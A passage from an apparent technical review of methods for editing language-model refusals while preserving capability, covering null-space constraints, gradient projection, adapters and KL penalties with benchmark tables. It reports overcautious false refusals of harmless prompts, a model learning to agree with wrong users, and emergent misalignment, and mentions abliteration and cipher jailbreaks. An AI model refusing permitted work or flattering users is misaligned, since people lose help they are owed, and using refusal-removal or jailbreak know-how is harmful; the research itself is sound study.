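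The biggest unknown is how steering affects long answers. Siu and colleagues generated at most 64 tokens and tested no reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. A vector applied at every token has many more chances to cause a mistake in a long answer, and each mistake can affect the steps that follow. This could be why Llama lost several points on GSM8K in one study while its multiple-choice reasoning barely changed in the other, though the two studies also steered different behaviours. Anyone who plans to steer a reasoning model should test it on full-length problems with the vector on throughout.

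## Null-space constraints on edits

Conditional steering leaves the model's answers to ordinary prompts unchanged only if its gate stays off. A null-space constraint needs no gate. The editor finds the directions in activation space along which activations from ordinary prompts have almost no component, and makes the edit depend only on those directions. The edit then has almost no effect on ordinary prompts, and the model answers them as before.

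### The construction

The editor runs the model on a large sample of ordinary prompts and stores the activations entering the chosen layer as the columns of a matrix, $K$. The layer multiplies them by its weights, $W$. If an edit adds a change $\Delta$ to those weights, the layer's output on the sample becomes

$$(W+\Delta)K = WK+\Delta K$$

so the output stays the same whenever $\Delta K=0$.

To find changes with this property, the editor computes the eigenvectors of $KK^{T}$. These are perpendicular directions that together span the space. Each has an eigenvalue, which is the sum of the squared components of the sampled activations along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that no sampled prompt uses the direction at all. Taking the unused directions as the columns of a matrix $U_0$ gives the projection

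$$P=U_0U_0^{T}$$

which keeps the part of an activation that lies along the unused directions and deletes the rest. Since $PK=0$, the editor can take any change $\Delta$ and use $\Delta P$ in its place, and the sampled prompts will not notice the difference.

Suppose ordinary prompts have activations such as (3,1,0) and (1,2,0), which use only the first two axes. The projection then keeps only the third number:

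$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the layer outputs a single number and the edit adds $\Delta=(2,-1,4)$ to its weights. The edit changes the output by $6-1+0=5$ for the ordinary prompt at (3,1,0) and by $4-1+12=15$ for a harmful prompt at (2,1,3). Projection turns $\Delta$ into (0,0,4), which leaves the output for the ordinary prompt unchanged but still changes the output for the harmful prompt by 12.

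The constraint limits which inputs trigger the change, but not what the change does. A null-space edit can write along any direction, including ones that ordinary prompts use constantly, but only in response to unusual input. Abliteration does the reverse, stopping a matrix from writing along one direction on every prompt.

The protection also holds across layers. If the first edited layer produces its usual output on an ordinary prompt, the next layer receives its usual input, and so on through the last layer.

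### Directions that are only nearly unused

In a real model, no direction is completely unused. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and the sample has 20,000 prompts, the prompts' activations will almost certainly have at least a small component in every direction, so the exact null space is empty. Editing methods therefore treat small eigenvalues as zero. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the constraint for editing facts, does this for eigenvalues below 0.01. *AlphaSteer* instead treats a fixed percentage of the directions, those with the smallest eigenvalues, as unused.

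The guarantee then becomes an approximation. If the ordinary prompt in the example is (3,1,0.1), the projected edit changes its output by 0.4, much less than the 5 from the unprojected edit. But an edit ten times as strong would change the output by 4. Because the change grows with the strength of the edit, an editor who tests a weak version can't assume that a stronger one is equally harmless.

A stricter limit reduces the leak but leaves fewer directions for the edit. If a harmful prompt has no component along any of them, the edit can't affect it.

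The choice of sample matters at least as much as the limit. Suppose the sample contains no code, and a coding prompt has the activation (2,1,2). The third axis looked unused only because the sample left out the prompts that use it, and the projected edit changes the output on this prompt by 8. The projection is guaranteed to protect only the prompts in $K$ and others that use the same directions.

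### AlphaEdit and its limits

AlphaEdit changes facts stored in a model, for example which city hosted an event. It edits the matrix that ends an MLP block. Earlier methods tried to keep other facts intact by adding a penalty for disturbing them, which the optimisation then traded off against learning the new facts. Fang and colleagues replaced the penalty with the projection:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

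Here $K_1$ holds the activations for the new facts and $V_1$ the outputs that would produce the new answers. The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects facts edited in earlier rounds. The editor computes $P$ once from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and can reuse it for any later edit.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, the earlier method AlphaEdit builds on. Scores on six language tasks, including MMLU, were still at their original level after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but were falling towards zero after 2,000 with the earlier methods. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, according to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*. Several later methods reuse AlphaEdit's projection.

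The protection was weaker for facts close to the edited ones. On one of the two test sets, the score for neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found in *AlphaEdit+* that the method struggles when new knowledge conflicts with the knowledge it protects, so they relaxed the constraint.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same success rates as the original paper, then extended the test to 10,000 edits. Llama 3 8B's performance declined after about 5,000 edits. Its MMLU score fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on XSTest, the false refusal benchmark, also dropped sharply. This limit probably matters less for editing refusals, which involves one change rather than thousands.

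Suresh and Hariharan found that the method largely failed on Gemma-2-2B, where only 45% of the edits succeeded. They suspect the cause is the step that rescales each MLP block's output, which also spoils abliteration in Gemma models. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, even though their results on tests based on answer probabilities looked fine. They could not tell whether the edits or a bug in the published code caused this. Anyone who edits a model this way should read some of its long answers before trusting its multiple-choice scores.

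### AlphaSteer

AlphaSteer applies the same projection to steering, in order to add refusals. Instead of a fixed vector, it adds one that it computes from the current activation:

$$h' = h + s\,MPh$$

The edit adds the vector $sMPh$ to the activation $h$, where $s$ is the strength. The projection $P$ maps activations from harmless prompts close to zero, so the vector added to them is also close to zero. The matrix $M$ is fitted by regression so that $MPh$ is close to the refusal direction $r$ when $h$ comes from a harmful prompt.

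In the three-dimensional example, let $r=(3,0,0)$. The harmful prompt at (2,1,3) has $Ph=(0,0,3)$, so $M$ must map (0,0,3) to (3,0,0), and the steered activation is (5,1,3). The ordinary prompt at (3,1,0) does not move, and a borderline prompt at (2,1,0.5) moves only to (2.5,1,0.5). The steering weakens gradually as a prompt becomes more ordinary, unlike a gate, which applies steering either fully or not at all.

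The tests covered seven kinds of jailbreak built from 100 harmful questions. The utility score averages four results: the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered, the win rate on AlpacaEval (which compares answers to everyday instructions), and accuracy on two mathematics tests. Each cell gives the average percentage of jailbreaks resisted, then the utility score:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
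|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Plain refusal vector | 100.0 / 29.1 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |
| Conditional steering | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 82.8 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 42.1 / 59.2 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9 / 64.0 | 47.1 / 63.9 | 43.9 / 53.4 |
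| Circuit Breaker | 84.4 / 43.6 | 86.6 / 33.9 | 70.1 / 58.4 |

The plain vector stopped almost every jailbreak but made Llama refuse 96% of the harmless XSTest prompts. AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many jailbreaks and kept the utility score within two points of the original on all three models. It also worked on a Gemma model, perhaps because it adds its vector directly to the residual stream, after the rescaling that may have made AlphaEdit fail.

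False refusals rose slightly on every model, with the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered falling by 1.2 points on Llama, 1.6 on Qwen and 2.8 on Gemma. The mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems per test, so a loss of several points could go undetected.

### Whether weak baselines enlarge the gap

The conditional-steering baseline, from Lee and colleagues, scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models. *AlphaSteer* attributes this to the gate, which apparently misclassified mathematics problems as harmful. If the gate opened on every mathematics problem, its threshold was badly set, and including such problems among the harmless examples used to choose the threshold would probably have fixed it.

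Llama's scores suggest another problem. Conditional steering did worse than the plain refusal vector, under which Llama still solved 37% and 65% of the two sets of problems. A gate that is always open is equivalent to ordinary steering, so conditional steering must have used a different vector or a greater strength. Siu and colleagues got good results from conditional steering with little effect on reasoning, although they were removing refusals and used multiple-choice tests.

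Most of the gap between conditional steering and AlphaSteer comes from conditional steering's zero scores on mathematics. If its gate had left those scores unchanged, its utility score would have been 61.8 on Llama, 70.9 on Qwen and 56.0 on Gemma. AlphaSteer's lead would then shrink from 37–46 points to 5–6.

AlphaSteer would still lead in a comparison at equal effect. On each model, it resisted more jailbreaks and had a higher utility score than any of the four rival methods, and weakening a rival until its utility recovered would leave it resisting even fewer jailbreaks. The fairest single comparison is probably with Jailbreak Antidote on Llama, because that method kept almost all of the model's utility. AlphaSteer leads there by 3 points of utility and 15 points of resistance, which is a much smaller gap than 67 against 29 but still a real improvement.

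### A run-time relative, DNAlign

In *DNAlign*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also apply the projection while the model runs. They train a small network to predict how highly people would rate an answer in progress. For each token, they look for a small adjustment to the activations that raises the predicted rating, and project it away from the main directions of the model's activations on 20,000 neutral prompts.

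On a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, a model judge's quality score rose from 5.36 to 6.16 out of 10 for Vicuna-7B and from 7.15 to 7.38 for Qwen-7B. RE-Control, a similar method without the projection, reached 5.94 and 7.25. On some purely harmless datasets, quality fell slightly below that of the unedited model.

This is weak evidence about capability. Dang and colleagues didn't use tests such as MMLU or GSM8K, and they measured coherence by how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a wrong answer can still score well. The method also increased the time to process 1,000 prompts one at a time from 51 minutes to 124, although the difference nearly disappeared when they processed ten at once.

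Fang and Tat-Seng Chua both worked on AlphaEdit, AlphaSteer and DNAlign, so the three papers are not independent support for the idea. Other groups developed the training methods below.

### Training inside the null space

Steering can't give an open model lasting refusals. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the constraint during training instead. Its method, NSPO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which a safety classifier scores the model's answers. Each training step computes a gradient, $G$, the change to the weights that would most quickly improve the score. NSPO replaces $G$ with $GP$, so every step, and therefore the total change to the weights, lies in the approximate null space.

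To compute $P$, Niu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts covering common sense, mathematics and code, and treated eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero. They then trained on about 11,000 safety examples, with no general examples mixed in. In this table, lower is better for the first two rows, which give the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
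| SORRY-Bench | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| HarmBench | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 27.6% → 27.1% | 74.8% → 75.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

DPO on safety labels alone lowered Llama's rate on SORRY-Bench to 14.8%, about as far as NSPO did, but it also reduced the model's scores by 12.9 points on GSM8K and 6.0 on MMLU. On Qwen, the same training caused almost no loss of capability, but it also had almost no effect on safety, so the Qwen comparison is not very informative.

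The best control is the same reinforcement learning without the projection. Niu and colleagues found that it made the models about as safe but clearly lowered their general scores. Adding a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original, protected the general scores but lost much of the safety. A KL penalty discourages every change in the model's answers, including the intended one, while the projection limits only changes on prompts like those in the sample. These results are good evidence that the projection itself preserves general scores without giving up much safety. It adds only about 5% to 8% to the time per training step.

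The mathematics prompts in the protected sample used to construct $P$ came from the GSM8K dataset, so the construction roughly guarantees a steady GSM8K score. The steady MMLU, MATH and LiveCodeBench scores are more informative. None of the seven capability tests directly measures false refusals, and Llama's three-point loss on AlpacaEval could partly reflect extra caution.

### Projecting away from other gradients

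Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect general ability in a different way. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, uses gradients where NSPO uses activations. For each ability they want to keep, they take a small set of reference examples and compute the gradient of the model's loss on it. A small change to the weights, $\delta$, alters that loss by approximately

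$$g_{\text{ref}}\cdot\delta$$

so a change perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$ leaves the loss roughly as it was. Before each training step, the method removes from the safety gradient whatever lies along the reference gradients, with the same subtraction that removes a refusal direction from an activation.

This is a much looser constraint than NSPO's. With two reference sets, it rules out only two directions in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Training can still move the weights in almost any direction, but the constraint protects only the average loss on each reference set, so the model can get worse at some reference examples as long as it improves on others. The approximation also holds only for small steps, and Sun and colleagues describe it as a local guarantee.

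They trained models for safety with supervised examples followed by DPO, with and without the projection. The first two rows measure safety, and higher is better throughout:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Plain | Projected | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Plain | Projected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
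| IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| GPQA | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The projection raised the headline figure, the average gain over the original model, from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This figure is misleading because it averages percentage changes over ten tests, so doubling a tiny score counts as much as doubling a large one. On Qwen, the rise from 0.5 to 3.0 on SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. Without SimpleQA, the projected version of Llama would have a lower average than the plain one.

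The separate scores are better evidence for projection. On Qwen, both versions ended up about equally safe, but plain training lowered the IFEval score by 12 points and projected training lowered it by less than one. However, the projected model scored 1.5 points lower than the plain one on MMLU. On Llama, the projected model scored 14 points higher than the plain one on IFEval but was also less safe, so part of that advantage may come from a weaker edit.

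Sun and colleagues also tested how much the protection depends on the reference examples. With DPO alone, Qwen's SimpleQA score fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting a set of helpful answers raised it only to 1.9%, while protecting a set about truthfulness raised it to 3.2%. When they protected both sets but computed the gradients only once, at the start, the score was 1.5%, no better than without projection, because the weights had moved and the old gradients no longer described what had to be preserved. Recomputing the gradients every five steps solved this. In supervised training, recomputing them lengthened a run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, still less than the 4 hours needed when they mixed in general examples instead.

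### Whether safety needs a subspace of its own

Ponkshe and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that any such projection can separate safety from usefulness. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. If safety had its own directions in the weights, separate from those for usefulness, they should have been among these.

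They then trained the models further, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective than keeping an equal share of the change along random directions. Changes along those directions seem to have a large effect, whatever their purpose.

Removing the part of the change along the safety directions didn't help either. When one training example in five was harmful and the rest were mathematics, this reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. In the activations, too, harmful prompts and mathematics prompts shared their main directions far more than chance would predict, and sometimes two sets of harmful prompts had less in common with each other than with the mathematics prompts.

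A defender of null-space edits can reply that an edit can protect ordinary activations without a separate safety subspace, as long as harmful prompts have some component along directions that ordinary prompts barely use. Suppose ordinary prompts use only the first two axes and a harmful prompt has the activation (4,2,1). The third component accounts for only about 5% of the squared length, so a comparison of the main directions would show almost complete overlap. But the projection keeps only that component, and the edit can scale it up as much as needed. The edit's output can then lie along a direction that both kinds of prompts use, because the constraint applies only to its input.

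AlphaSteer's results support the reply. The vectors it added were much shorter for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks, so the two kinds of prompt must differ in the little-used directions. NSPO's strong safety results also suggest that those directions have enough room to train a model to refuse.

But the room for such edits is limited, as we would expect from Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample of ordinary prompts from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety got worse, which would not happen if ordinary and harmful prompts differed cleanly. A stricter eigenvalue limit had the same effect. On Llama, AlphaSteer showed a similar loss of safety against jailbreaks that hide the request in a cipher. It stopped 63% of these attacks, while the plain refusal vector stopped all of them.

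Both sides seem to be right about different things. Safety isn't stored in a separate part of the model that an editor could lock or remove, but an edit can still leave responses to a chosen set of ordinary prompts nearly unchanged. Each prompt added to that set restricts the edit further.

It is also unclear what the little-used directions represent. Many jailbreaks use elaborate role-play, coded text or strings of nonsense characters, and an edit could respond to these unusual formats rather than to the harm. XSTest wouldn't reveal this, because its harmless prompts are short, plain questions. A better test would use harmless requests in the same formats, such as an innocent role-play or a recipe in cipher. If the edited model refuses those, the sample of ordinary prompts needs to include requests like them.

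AlphaSteer, NSPO and orthogonal gradient projection all make models refuse more. Using a null-space constraint to reduce false refusals would be harder, because the edit would have to change the model's behavior on harmless prompts that look harmful while preserving it on all others, both ordinary and truly harmful. Wang and colleagues' method is a simple version of this, since it protects only the direction for true refusals. Protecting the full range of harmful prompts would be safer, but the harmless prompts resemble them closely, so few directions may be left for the edit.

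## Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Null-space methods restrict which inputs an edit can respond to. A more common precaution is to limit how many directions the edit can use, as a low-rank adapter does. Many people train adapters simply because they need far less memory than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Adapters may or may not also do less damage to the model's capabilities.

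### What an adapter can change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Either $B$ or $A$ starts at zero, so their product is zero and training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the editor can keep the adapter as a separate file that can be switched off, or add $BA$ to $W$ permanently.

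The adapter takes the dot product of the input with each row of $A$, scales the matching column of $B$ by the result, and adds it to the output. A rank-1 adapter can therefore respond to only one input direction and change the output along only one direction, but that is enough for a drastic edit. Abliteration subtracts $\alpha\,rr^{T}W$ from each matrix $W$ it edits. This is the column $\alpha r$ times the row $r^{T}W$, so a rank-1 adapter on each matrix could reproduce it exactly.

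Low rank also doesn't guarantee that an edit affects only the intended prompts. In the running example, refused prompts average (4,2) and harmless prompts, which the model answers, average (1,2). A rank-1 adapter with $A=(2,-1)$ gives 6 for the average refused prompt and 0 for the average harmless one, so it leaves the harmless one unchanged. Another rank-1 adapter, with $A=(1,1)$, gives 6 and 3, so it shifts the average harmless prompt half as much as the average refused one. Training determines $A$, and an ordinary training loss doesn't favour the first adapter unless the data include harmless prompts.

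### Why a small change can spread

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, studied "fine-tuning spillover", in which training on a few examples changes a model's outputs on inputs that nobody meant to affect. A small change $\delta$ to the weights changes the output for a prompt by about $g\cdot\delta$, where the gradient $g$ is the output's sensitivity to each weight.

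Suppose a model has two weights. Its output on the prompt to be edited has the gradient (1,0), and its output on an unrelated prompt has the gradient (0.8,0.6). The smallest weight change that raises the first output by 1 is (1,0), which also raises the second by 0.8. If both outputs were a hundred times as sensitive to the weights, with gradients (100,0) and (80,60), a change a hundredth the size, (0.01,0), would raise the first output by 1, but the spillover to the second would still be 0.8.

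Awasthi and colleagues prove a general version for models trained by gradient descent on a few examples with a squared-error loss. Leaving out constants and smaller terms,

$$\text{spillover} \ \ge\ \gamma^2 \times \text{average squared change on the training examples}$$

The overlap, $\gamma$, is the weakest response of the model's outputs on unrelated inputs to any direction in which training on the examples can move the weights. If $\gamma$ is substantial, the edit must also change those outputs.

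The smallest edit is not always the safest. In the two-weight example, the change (1,−1.33) moves the weights further than the smallest edit does, but it raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Orthogonal gradient projection, from the last section, would find this change. Plain training wouldn't, because it follows the gradient of the training example.

The experiments used linear regression and very small neural networks. A penalty on weight movement reduced the movement, but spillover stayed large wherever the overlap was large. The bound weakens as the number of training examples grows, and Awasthi and colleagues haven't yet tested it on real language models. The bound is a good reason not to assume a small edit is safe, but it doesn't predict how much a particular refusal edit will spill over.

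### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known evidence for adapters comes from an older model, Llama-2-7B. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained it on programming and mathematics and measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the model averaged 41.4% on those tests with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with a rank-64 adapter.

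The adapter also learned less, reaching 41.7% on the HumanEval coding test after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. A rank-256 adapter reached 49.8% and still forgot less than full fine-tuning, so some of the adapters' advantage in programming came from changing the model more precisely. In mathematics, a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

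Later work supports the advantage but suggests that it depends on the learning rate. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but that they forgot more with a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger. The learning rate can also affect which method seems to learn better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to spot unsafe prompts and at first could not establish whether adapters matched full fine-tuning. A better-chosen rate raised the adapter's accuracy by 1.9 points, and the two methods then tested as equivalent.

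### The safety tax

Refusal training has done some of its worst damage to reasoning models. Training a model to reason tends to weaken its refusals, so developers add safety training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the resulting loss of reasoning ability in *Safety Tax*. They fully fine-tuned three 32B models on 1,000 harmful requests, using one of two kinds of answer. DirectRefusal answers contain one short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain answers contain long reasoning before the final response.

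| Model | GPQA: before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Training on DirectRefusal, a set of a thousand short refusals, lowered s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary chat model that s1.1-32B was built from scores 40.8%, so the model lost more than it had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores less, but it also did less to reduce harmful answers. On LIMO-32B, it lowered the score by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers at all.

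*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a remedy based on reinforcement learning, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop. This definition doesn't account for how much safer the training made the model.

Some of the lost score probably reflects refusals rather than lost ability. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, gave the smaller s1.1-7B the same kind of training. The original model answered all the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the trained model answered 49.8%. A model that declines half of a set of harmless prompts may well decline some science questions too. It was also trained to stop reasoning after one sentence, which would lower its score on any test that needs a long calculation.

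### Whether adapters avoid the tax

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP blocks made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their mathematics, science and coding scores close to the originals'. The 14B model's score fell a little on coding, as did the 8B model's on AIME, a competition with 30 problems. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted safety against reasoning after every pass through the data, so the comparison doesn't depend on when they stopped training.

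The experiments used the same learning rate for low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, so a lower rate might have done less damage to the fully fine-tuned models. They also didn't test jailbreaks or false refusals.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, did test jailbreaks, on ordinary chat models. They trained each model on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. A third version used full fine-tuning with 12,000 ordinary examples mixed in:

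| Model and training | Jailbreaks that worked | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full, ordinary data mixed in | 16.25% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
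| Full, ordinary data mixed in | 15.30% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| Adapter, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 56.70% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.00% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Full, ordinary data mixed in | 29.35% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.15% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

The Llama results come closest to a comparison at equal effect. The adapter and plain full fine-tuning both stopped nearly every jailbreak, but full fine-tuning lowered the MATH-500 score by 13 points and the adapter lowered it by 0.2. That is strong evidence for the adapter in this setting. The collapse on MMLU is less informative, because guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores 9% isn't answering many of the questions. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that such models often refused harmless requests.

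Training the adapters on preference data instead of supervised examples barely reduced the capability of Qwen and Llama, but it stopped fewer jailbreaks than full fine-tuning on safety data alone. On Qwen, 29.4% of jailbreaks still worked with the adapters, compared with 16.0% with full fine-tuning.

An adapter can also preserve capability because it has learned very little. Xie and colleagues trained one on DirectRefusal with s1.1-7B stored in 4 bits. The average reasoning score was 58.0%, against 57.8% before training, but the safety score also stayed where it started, at 38.3%. The reasoning score alone would have made the training look successful. Their learning rate was a fifth of the one Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, which may be why the adapter learned so little.

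Xie and colleagues got much better results by changing the data. They asked the model itself to rewrite the refusals and the reasoning in its own words before training on them. These are the averages for s1.1-7B, with reasoning measured on four tests and safety on three:

| Training on DirectRefusal | Reasoning | Safe answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Full, original wording | 18.5% | 99.5% |
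| Full, the model's own wording | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| Adapter, original wording | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| Adapter, the model's own wording | 59.2% | 98.7% |

Full fine-tuning on the reworded data preserved 30 more points of reasoning than fine-tuning on the original data, but lost 3 points of safety. This is probably because the model already gives its own phrasing a high probability, so training needs to change the model less. Huang and colleagues had suspected something similar when training on SafeChain, whose answers came from a DeepSeek model, lowered reasoning by only one point in the DeepSeek model they tested. Rewording helped much less with another set of refusals, STAR-1, where it raised reasoning from 40.7% to 44.1%.

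The adapter trained on reworded data had the best result in the table, with no measurable loss of capability. That result comes from one run on one model, and it is odd that the same set-up learned nothing from the original wording. Xie and colleagues also don't report a false refusal rate for models trained on reworded answers, and anyone who wants to copy the method should check that rate first.

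### How much rank is enough

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of when adapters work, based on linear regression. Suppose the new task needs an update of rank $k_0$ and the editor allows rank $k$. If $k$ is at least $k_0$, the loss on the old task is at most about

$$C\,\frac{k-k_0}{D}$$

Here $C$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing about the old task, and $D$ measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. If refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 8, the spare rank is 7. The loss on the old task could then rise by up to 7% of $C$ if the old ability is spread over 100 directions, or up to 70% if it is spread over 10. This happens because training uses the spare directions to suppress parts of the old ability, which act as noise in the new task.

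This fits the finding that rank 1 did at least as well as higher ranks. But the theory assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular parts of the input, which nearly rules out the entanglement that people editing a model worry about.

It also predicts that adapters will protect simple abilities poorly. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small chat model, to refuse, the adapter no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance on three language tests. They consider instruction following simpler than reasoning. However, Mou and colleagues' adapters worked well on chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the poor trade-off could instead be due to the small model's size.

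### Mixing in ordinary data

An editor can also protect capability by adding ordinary examples to the training data, with either an adapter or full fine-tuning. In the table from Mou and colleagues, this kept Llama and Mistral from collapsing but lost much of the safety gain. They also mixed 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 ordinary ones, and found that more ordinary data preserved more capability but let more jailbreaks succeed. Changing the source of the ordinary data produced the same trade-off, so the editor has to search for a good mixture, and each trial is a full training run.

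Ordinary examples train a model to imitate the answers they contain, so they can also damage it if those answers are worse than its own or just written differently.

### Penalising KL from the original

A KL penalty uses the original model as the standard instead. The editor collects a set of retained prompts, on which behaviour should stay the same, and trains with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{edit}} + \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{edited}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}})$$

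where the second term is an average over the retained prompts and $\beta$ sets its weight. Because the penalty covers only those prompts, it doesn't directly oppose the intended change, as Niu and colleagues' KL penalty did. If the original model writes the answers for a mixed-in dataset, mixing has almost the same goal as a KL penalty, since both then pull the edited model towards the original's probabilities.

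A self-published experiment from 2025 compared seven ways to use a small set of retained examples. The researchers wanted a model to learn what its training data taught without picking up bad conduct elsewhere, which they called selective generalization. This is the reverse of a refusal edit, because they were trying to preserve the model's values while training something else.

In one test, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good conduct to try to preserve its behavior on every other subject. Without protection, such training makes a model behave badly on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the other test, they trained a 2B Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. The users in the data were always right, so the model learned to agree with them, and the researchers tried to preserve its readiness to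 correct a user who was wrong.

The simple KL penalty didn't remove the trade-off, but it gave a better one than more elaborate methods, such as holding internal activations in place or training adapters to stay perpendicular to one another. Mixing in the retained examples prevented the bad behavior only when the researchers weighted them so heavily that the model learned less of its task.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to mixing, because some of the 300 "good" answers were good only relative to a worse alternative. Mixing trains the model to reproduce their faults, whereas the penalty uses them only as text on which to match the original model. Results in the Gemma test also varied widely between runs.

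An editor who wants to change refusals and preserve capability can use the same formula with retained prompts on arithmetic, coding and general knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how well this works, but it suggests that the choice of prompts matters, because retained examples mainly protected subjects close to their own. For instance, only examples about common divisors stopped the Gemma model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors.

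*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a different penalty to adapter training. The method uses sample data to estimate which weight changes would hurt old abilities most, and penalises those changes more heavily. Training a plain adapter still caused substantial forgetting, and the penalty recovered about 4 points. Broader sample data protected old abilities better. This penalty is closer to what Awasthi and colleagues recommend than a uniform limit on weight changes is, because it takes account of their direction.

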